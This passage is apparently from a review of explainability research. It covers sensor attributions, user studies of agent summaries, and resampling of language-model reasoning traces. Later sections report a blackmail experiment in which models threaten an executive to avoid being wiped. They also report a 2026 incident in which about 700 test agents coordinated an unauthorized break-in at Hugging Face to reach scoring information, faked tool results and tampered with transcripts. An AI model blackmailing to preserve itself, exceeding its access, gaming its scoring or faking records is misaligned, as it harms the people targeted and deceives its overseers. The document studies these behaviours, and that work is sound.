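Which method is better depends on the question. For someone worried about a faulty distance sensor, marginal values come closer to measuring what matters, which is how the network responds when the distance reading changes and the joint readings don't. Predicting what happens if an object knocks the arm requires the causal effects. Remman and colleagues could have tested either case directly, by feeding the network a false distance or by turning a joint, but they did neither. Three moments are also too few to show what the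 controller usually relies on. They could have computed both kinds of value for every step of the 15 runs to see whether the contrast persists.

### Choosing sensors for a fusion controller

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, went further by acting on a ranking of inputs and measuring the result. Their controller shapes the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). The controller has 146 inputs: 114 magnetic sensors, 20 coil currents, the plasma current and 11 numbers that describe the desired shape. It sends commands to the magnetic coils' power supplies.

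Sensors often fail, so in each training run the researchers hid every magnetic sensor with a probability of 30%. They also gave the network an extra output that estimates how far the plasma's boundary is from its target at eight points. To rank the inputs, they measured how strongly this estimate responds to each one and averaged over simulated runs that they had kept out of training:

sᵢ = E[ ‖∂Δp̂ / ∂oᵢ‖ ]

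Here oᵢ is input i and Δp̂ is the estimated deviation at the eight points.

As an engineer would expect, the highest-ranked sensors were close to the eight points and to the inner wall, where the gap between plasma and wall is smallest. The researchers also trained networks with 10%, 50% and 70% of the sensors hidden. The four rankings had pairwise correlations above 0.96 across all inputs, but only between 0.77 and 0.90 among the 60 highest-ranked inputs. This shows that the ranking is repeatable, but it could still be misleading if the method has the same bias each time.

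Sorokin and colleagues therefore kept only the highest-ranked sensors, hid the rest, and compared how the controller performed with these sensors and with random selections of the same size. Each selection contained the same shares of the two sensor types, and they averaged the results over five random selections. With 58 of the 114 sensors, the controller trained at 30% had a mean boundary error of 5.7 cm using the top-ranked sensors and 8.1 cm using random ones.

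This is good evidence that the ranking is informative about control. The gradients explain the network's estimate of the plasma's shape, not its commands to the coils, but the test measures the shape that those commands produce. The test also avoids a problem with hiding the paddle in Pong, because this network had trained with missing sensors. The version trained with only 10% of sensors hidden did badly on small sets of sensors, even when they were chosen using the ranking.

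The other 56 sensors may still be useful. In a separate evaluation with the 81 sensors that were working in actual DIII-D sessions, the same controller's mean error was only 4.1 cm. However, the versions trained with 50% or 70% of the sensors hidden performed best when some sensors were left out. The low-ranked sensors may have added noise, but these versions had also had little training with a full set.

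The ranking places the coil currents about four orders of magnitude below the top sensors, and Sorokin and colleagues infer that the network hardly uses them to estimate the shape. But the size of a gradient depends on the input's unit, and one ampere is tiny compared with the 100 amperes of random noise that the researchers added to the coil current readings in training. If they computed the gradients per ampere, the low scores may largely reflect the choice of unit. The removal test can't settle this because it hid only magnetic sensors.

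## User studies of people shown single decisions, summaries or both

The engineers in these case reports could check an attribution against physics, or hide a sensor and measure the result. Most people who rely on a controller can do neither, and even researchers have read too much into saliency maps. User studies test whether explanations help people who can't make these checks. They measure satisfaction (whether people like the explanation), confidence (how sure they are of their conclusions) and correct judgement (whether those conclusions are right).

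Early results for explanations of single decisions were modest. Huber and colleagues review studies of image classifiers in which saliency maps helped people predict the classifier's decision, but people were right only about 60% of the time. Two earlier teams studied game-playing agents and found no clear advantage from saliency maps when people had to predict the agent's next action.

### Choosing which moments to show

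A *policy summary* is a short set of clips of an agent at work. Somebody has to choose the clips, and Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, automate the choice by giving every state an importance:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s. A state is important if the worst action would cost a lot compared with the best. In their experiments, the program works as follows:

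1. It runs the agent through 50 games and computes the importance of each state.
2. It keeps the five most important states, dropping the lowest-ranked whenever it finds a better one. After adding a state, it waits 50 steps before considering another.
3. Around each chosen state it saves a clip of 40 successive states, including the 10 that follow the chosen one.

The five clips can be nearly identical, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

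Both versions favour extreme situations. A viewer who sees five narrow escapes from ghosts can't tell whether they happen in every game or in one game in 50. Amir and Amir say that summaries should convey how likely the states are. The selection also depends on the agent's estimates. If an agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous, it may assign similar values to approaching a ghost and fleeing from it. The program would then rate the encounter as unimportant and leave out a fault that viewers need to see.

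To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they chose the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were misleading, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

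Participants' confidence did not match how well they chose. In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. For the easiest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made them more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did, without a detectable gain in correct choices. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

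### Selected clips and saliency maps in Pacman

Huber and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to compare the value of choosing good moments with that of explaining each decision. They trained one Pacman agent with the normal game reward, one with rewards only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

This version of the game has nine actions, some of which overlap, and the agents largely ignored a few of them. The value estimates for neglected actions can be arbitrarily low, so Huber and colleagues measured importance as the gap between the best and second-best actions, instead of the original gap between the best and worst. This can shift the clips people see from moments when one move would be disastrous to moments when one move is clearly best. For example, if four moves have values of 100, 98, 97 and −50, the original gap is 150 and the new one is 2.

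The 133 participants were in four groups of 33 or 34. Each group saw either random or selected clips, with or without saliency maps. Each summary had five clips, and the maps came from a version of LRP that highlights only the most relevant areas. No group saw local explanations alone, because a saliency map always belongs to a particular state, which someone has to choose.

In one task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects as most important to it. They gained points for objects on the researchers' answer key and lost points for others. In the other task, they chose the better player from each pair of agents.

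| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects, all three agents | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between two agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after the strategy task, from 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Without maps, selecting the clips improved the object score (p = 0.008), the choice of agent (p = 0.014) and satisfaction with the strategy task (p = 0.021). With maps, it improved the object score (p = 0.00003) and satisfaction (p = 0.035), but the gain in choice of agent was small and not significant (p = 0.18).

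The saliency maps produced no significant improvement. Two results came close. With maps, people shown random clips chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062), and people shown selected clips wrote better descriptions of the strategies, scoring 2.13 instead of 1.50 (p = 0.088). But Huber and colleagues report nine tests of whether maps help, and about one would fall below 0.1 by chance alone. They also tested only for improvement. For random clips, the p-value for the object score was 0.965, so a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.035. Maps on uninformative moments may have made people worse at this task.

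Many participants seem not to have used the maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications in the strategy task mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did when they compared agents. In pilot studies, an agent's saliency was spread widely because it had not yet learned what was important, but some people thought the agent was good because it seemed to consider more information. Seventeen participants with AI training watched the videos when choosing between agents. Those with maps did better, but each group had only four or five people, so this result is only a suggestion for further work.

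Huber and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation complement each other. The selected clips helped people name the agents' goals, such as power pills, while the maps helped them notice that the agents relied on the area around Pacman. The evidence that the maps helped is weaker than it looks, because the answer key counted Pacman's position as every agent's source of information, so participants could earn credit for it by repeating what the map highlighted.

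### Showing which rewards an agent expects

Saliency maps leave people to work out how a highlighted area affects the decision. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced them with *reward decomposition*, which divides the estimated future reward by its source:

Q(s, a) = Σ over c of Q_c(s, a)

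Each c is one kind of reward, such as the reward for driving fast. The network learns a separate estimate for each kind and chooses the action with the highest total. Researchers have to build this into the network before training, so they can't add it to a controller that is already trained.

Suppose a car can move right or speed up, with these estimates:

| Action | Right-hand lane | Speed | Changing lanes | Total |
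|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Speed up | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The totals show only that the car prefers to move right, while the separate estimates show that moving right loses 3 points of expected reward for speed and gains 4 for being in the right-hand lane.

Septon and colleagues ran one study with a simulated motorway (127 participants after screening) and one with Pacman (159). They again compared random and selected moments, with and without the local explanation. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it prioritised neither.

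Reward decomposition improved participants' answers in both the motorway and Pacman studies, whether the moments shown were random or selected. With selected moments, p was 0.018 in the motorway study and below 0.001 in the Pacman study. Selecting the moments without showing the decomposition helped only in Pacman (p = 0.002). Adding selected moments to the decomposition did not significantly improve answers overall in either study.

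The combination did look better for one motorway agent, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified its preference 55% of the time with both explanations, 44% with decomposition of random moments, and 26% or less with clips alone, but the confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap. For the Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, even the best group was right only 31% of the time, about what guessing among three answers would give.

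The Pacman bars may have contributed to this failure, because they covered only the chosen action. If Pacman expects 10 points from pills whichever way it turns, and 3 points from a blue ghost only if it turns left, the pills have the largest bar, but the ghost is the reason to turn left. The chess example had the same problem with White's queen. The motorway study avoided it by showing bars for every action.

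Two features of the design also favoured reward decomposition. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well, since the bars display the quantities that participants had to rank. In Pacman, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' estimated values, which the bars show. People with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, and this difference may also have affected the comparison with clips.

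The improvement in judgement hardly affected how people felt. In the motorway study, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In the Pacman study, average ratings were between 5.34 and 5.39 for all three groups given an explanation. These ratings did not reflect the main result, which was that the groups with reward decomposition answered much better than the group with selected clips.

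### Local estimates, a global graph or both

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared local, global and combined explanations of an agent that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An attacker sometimes forces harmful actions on the agent. A protected version of the agent adds one of three safety methods, such as a separate policy trained to avoid collisions.

The local explanation gives the expected task reward and the estimated risk for individual high-risk states. The global explanation is a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action, labelled with the probability that it leads to the next node. The combined explanation, xSRL, adds the reward and risk estimates to the graph.

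The study had 270 participants, 30 for each pairing of an explanation with a safety method. They had to predict the agent's action in a high-risk state, give the reason for it, and say whether the agent would reach the goal safely. They also chose the safer of two agents. The last column of the table averages the results for the three safety methods:

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
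|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Global | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Combined | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graph helped, especially with the unprotected agent. Shefin and colleagues say the results confirm that combining the graph with local estimates is best, but the evidence is weak. The scores for the unprotected agent are identical with and without the local estimates. For protected agents, each percentage comes from 270 answers, so a gap of less than 4 points is about one standard error. The reported scores for a safety method called RRL-MF are 40.2% correct with the graph alone and 78.9% with the combination, which would be a much larger advantage. The 40.2% is probably a mistake, since it would have to be about 68% to match the average of 74% in the table.

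People's confidence again did not match their accuracy. With local explanations of a safety method called AdvExRL, only 40% of people chose the safer agent, below the 50% expected by chance, yet 52.6% of confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. With the graph for RRL-MF, 90% chose correctly, but only 44.8% of ratings were that high. These confidence percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people in groups of 30, so it is unclear whose ratings they include.

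Participants also watched videos of the agent succeeding, failing under attack, and succeeding with protection. Some of their correct answers may have come from these videos. A group that watched the videos without receiving an explanation would have shown how many.

### Liking an explanation without judging better

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) report the widest gap between preference and judgement in *SySLLM*. Their program translates 50 recorded runs into text and prompts a language model to describe the agent's general behaviour. In a study with 192 participants, they compared these written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos for three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door.

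Written summaries scored higher than video summaries on every measure of satisfaction, and 75.5% of participants considered them better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to identify the summarised agent from three videos, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any agent, and the small differences did not consistently favour either format. For an agent that could see only a few squares around it, participants given text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.39).

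Several participants commented that they valued the text for explaining the reasons behind the agent's actions, and one wrote, "I identified many strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model received descriptions of what the agent observed and did but had no access to the agent's code or network, so any reasons it gave were guesses from behaviour, much like those a person might make from a video.

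Admoni and colleagues also had six graduate students compare the summaries with videos of the agents. The students endorsed about 82% of the points, but all six rejected a claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls". Comparing summaries with video is a useful check for invented behaviour but not for invented reasons, because two policies can look the same on video and depend on different inputs.

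Ratings can also depend on how a study is run. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that summaries of how several agents coordinate their tasks improved answers to questions about coordination in a study with 20 people. The researchers told participants how accurate their answers were before asking them to rate the summaries. Participants who learned that they had done well may have given higher ratings for that reason.

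### When a helpful explanation misdescribes the network

These scores don't measure whether an explanation describes the network accurately. Shefin and colleagues found that their graph predicted the agent's action 63% of the time for the agent without attacks, but only 32% to 34% of the time for the three protected agents. People who used the graphs for those agents answered 77% of the questions correctly. The questions were broad enough that a poor guide to individual actions could still lead to the right answer. Someone deciding when to take over from the agent might need to predict its individual actions.

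The saliency maps in Pacman had a related weakness. Huber and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and found that their maps did not sufficiently reflect the last layers, which compute the values of the actions. They conclude that the maps don't discriminate between actions. Such a map might help someone describe the agent's strategy, but it doesn't show why the agent went left rather than right.

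Some studies ask people to predict actions, but word the question so that the explanation supplies the answer. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asks participants whether an explanation is reasonable, whether it is helpful, and what the agent will do next "according to the explanation". The last question tests whether participants understood the explanation, as the human study in *ReShap* did with its decision tree. The decision trees fitted to the agents in this work match their behaviour between 83% and 100% of the time, so someone could follow a tree perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. Scoring answers against the agent's recorded actions in new states would test both whether people understood the explanation and whether it was right about the agent.

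Finding faults is harder to study than choosing the better player, because an agent can play well and still rely on the wrong input. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial that partly addresses this by testing whether 70 people can identify what in the agent's surroundings led to an unexpected or undesirable action. The trial also tests the hypothesis that explanations will raise trust. Higher trust would be a good result only if the agent deserved it, and an accurate explanation of a serious fault should lower it.

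A further test would give some participants an explanation taken from a different agent. If they were as satisfied and confident as everyone else, those ratings would be weak evidence that an explanation was accurate. Researchers could also use Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle, ask people to predict what happens when that paddle freezes, and compare the predictions with the agent's actual play.

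## Language-model agents: one transcript against many

Unlike Pong agents, many language models write out reasons in plain English before they act. These reasons may not explain what the model did or predict what it will do next time, though a reader may be tempted to assume they do.

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software that runs it draws one at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different reasoning and a different decision on the next run. One transcript, including the reasons in it, is a single draw from a distribution of possible transcripts. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that studying one draw is not enough to find out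 what causes the model's behaviour.

Researchers studying language-model agents therefore often collect transcripts and compare their outcomes, instead of averaging attributions to input features as in work on game players and machines.

### Cutting a trace at one sentence

The text that a model writes before its answer is its *reasoning trace*. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much one sentence in a trace affects the answer:

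1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence, and let the model continue 100 times from there, so that it writes something new in that place.
3. From the second set, drop the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the old one. A program judges this by converting sentences to vectors and comparing them.
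4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

If p₊(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a with the sentence, and p₋(a) the share without it, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ over a of p₋(a) log( p₋(a) / p₊(a) )

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 90% of the time with the sentence. If it is right only 40% of the time without the sentence, the importance is about 0.75. If it is still right 88% of the time without the sentence, the importance is about 0.002.

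Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces had 144 sentences on average, so analysing every sentence in a trace of that length takes about 14,400 continuations.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply in sentence 13, where the model starts to convert the number to decimal.

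An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It misses the turning point at sentence 13 because the model has announced the conversion but not yet done it. Across all the traces, the older method ranks calculations as the most important sentences, while resampling gives more weight to plans and expressions of doubt. A calculation that the answer depends on may still have little importance under resampling if the plan before it made it almost inevitable.

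The estimates are noisy for sentences that the model nearly always writes in some form, because the third step then leaves few continuations to compare, sometimes fewer than ten.

### A stated motive with little effect

Macar and colleagues used resampling to check a conclusion that a single trace seems to support. In their scenario, taken from earlier research, a model managing a fictional company's email reads that an executive will wipe the model at 5 pm. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair, and models sometimes threaten to expose him. The models' traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", so a reader of one trace would probably conclude that the model turned to blackmail to save itself.

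The researchers collected 20 traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Models often return to an idea a few sentences after the sentence expressing it is replaced. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to resample before the idea stayed out of the trace, and measured importance using only continuations in which it never came back. All kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important before this correction, but afterwards sentences that set out a plan stood out, while statements of self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-answer example, a score that small is roughly the difference between 90% and 88%. Self-preservation was also the easiest idea to remove, disappearing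 after about one to four attempts.

Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are more like rationalisations than causes. They call this a null finding and acknowledge that the model's internal processing may not match what it writes.

The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt in every continuation, which is another reason for caution. If they already push the model towards blackmail, a sentence that repeats the threat will add little, even if the threat drives the decision. A researcher could test whether it does by deleting the planned wipe, keeping the affair, and counting how often the model still resorts to blackmail. Others changed the situation in a similar way when they froze the paddle in Pong.

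### Sentences the model would not have written

The choice of replacement text matters as much here as the choice of values for missing features did. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model in a different context. These insertions hardly changed how often the model blackmailed. They then had the model generate sentences at that point in the trace and kept the ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some reduced blackmail by up to 100%.

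Adding a handwritten sentence to a transcript can produce a text that the model would never generate, much as marginal Shapley values rely on road signs that no vehicle meets. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the added sentence were not there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, but after only 11.4% of those it had generated itself. An experimenter who tested only handwritten expressions of doubt might have concluded that doubt has no effect.

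Resampling can also reveal influences that don't appear in a trace. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they took a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of the trace and let it finish 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This increase was usually gradual, so a reader would often not find a single sentence where the reasoning went wrong.

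### Combining hundreds of traces

These experiments examine a few traces intensively. To find out how a model judges job applications in general, Macar and colleagues did the reverse. For each of eight CVs and four versions of the candidate's name, they generated 500 traces and just one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped the sentences for each CV into 32 clusters by meaning and calculated each cluster's effect:

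Effect(C) = average over sentences in C of [ p(yes after the sentence) − p(yes before it) ]

Here "yes" means the model recommends an interview. One continuation gives almost no information about a single sentence, but the noise averages out over a large cluster.

Averaging the effects over all sentences would give zero, because the probability of a yes before a sentence is already the average over everything the model might write next. Conditional Shapley values cancel for the same reason. Grouping the sentences by meaning keeps the direction of each effect.

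Sentences that call the candidate overqualified, for example, push the model strongly towards rejection. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already determined the decision. Ranking sentences by how often they accompany rejections would have put this sentence near the top.

The model almost never mentions race or sex in its reasoning, but sentences with a favourable effect tended to appear more often when the candidate had a stereotypically Black female name than a White male one. The correlation was 0.25 (p = 0.004), so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between clusters. A single trace could not show this pattern, which is a difference in how often the model writes certain sentences.

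### Circuits for one prompt and for many

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses Anthropic's *attribution graphs* to trace how a model's internal features contribute to one another and finally to the next token. Each graph covers one prompt. It includes only the features active on that prompt, and it holds fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between tokens. A different wording can activate other features and produce a different graph.

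This makes an attribution graph a local explanation, even though it can contain far more detail than a saliency map. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as evidence that certain mechanisms operate in particular contexts. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

A *circuit* is a set of connections inside the model meant to account for a whole task. One common way to find a circuit is EAP-IG, which estimates how much the output would change if the signal along each connection came from an altered prompt. It combines these estimates over a batch of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections. This is again an aggregated attribution, but to the model's internal parts.

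Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, find that the resulting circuits change substantially when researchers draw a new batch of prompts from the same source, and also when they rephrase the prompts. Both kinds of variation bear on generalisation. The first is partly an estimation problem, and Wu and colleagues present a new method that substantially reduces it. The second arises because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. More prompts with the same template would not reveal this, and pooling several templates could merge two mechanisms into one circuit, just as an average saliency profile can merge two modes of play.

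The method's settings also affect which circuit is found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compares circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. For a task called Greater-Than in a Llama model, combining scores by their median instead of their sum, and also changing how the altered signal was chosen, lowered the similarity to a reference circuit to 0.086. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share only about 16. On another task, two variants of the method produced circuits with a similarity of 0.071. These figures measure sensitivity to the analyst's choices, not to the sample of prompts, but anyone who claims to have found *the* circuit for a task has to address both.

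### The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to explain the behaviour of the whole population from the agents' transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long.

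The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could conclude. They first had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, which it found with a simple text search for agents that had used the board. To check the coverage of the combined set of about 1,300, the investigators picked 100 board messages at random and had AI agents look for their authors. These agents found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for nearly all the rest.

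This is good coverage of the agents that used the board. But the test launched tens of thousands of agents, and the search left out those that never found the board or ignored it. The transcripts therefore can't show how the agents that joined differed from the others.

Nobody could read so much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as a classifier. It searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, listing the relevant passages and rating their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then examined the highest-rated passages and random samples, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand.

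The claims about what the agents did and why rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | A sweep of all 1,300 or so transcripts |
| Almost all who joined wanted information about how the test was scored | Labels for 100 agents that joined around the same hour |
| Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task | Classifiers run on 10 to 30 transcripts |
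| Agents very rarely considered alerting people | A sweep of all transcripts, which found 3 to 6 examples |
| They didn't alert people because it wasn't their task or they saw no way to do so | The same 3 to 6 examples |

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Of the 100 agents in the second row, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score them, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Agents could have several labels, but when the classifier was limited to one main motive per agent, the scoring program accounted for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Only 21 of the 100 received the label for helping other agents, although the report quotes many striking statements of that kind. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail.

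In the third row, the classifiers found no agent that took the attack to be a legitimate part of its task, but this result is weaker than it may sound. If 10% of agents had thought so, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 4% of the time, and a sample of 10 about 35% of the time.

A larger sample wouldn't correct mistakes by the classifier. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of this model. The results also depended on how a behaviour was defined. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts, while looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering gave about 50%. The transcripts were not fully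 reliable either, since at least 96 contained tool results that the agents had faked. The fakes the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests, but the sweep missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the board.

The agents also influenced one another. Hundreds turned to Hugging Face within hours after one of them posted a working method, and many shared the false belief that a program would read their transcripts to check for cheating. One hundred agents that read the same board provide much less evidence than 100 agents working separately. The incident is closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often such a group forms and turns to an attack.

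Even a perfect count of stated motives would not establish whether those motives caused the agents to join the attack, as the blackmail experiment shows. To test this, a researcher could cut a transcript just before an agent joins, remove the idea that Hugging Face might hold information about the scoring, and count how many continuations still lead to the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for about 95% of the agents because they had no access to the internal model behind them, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.
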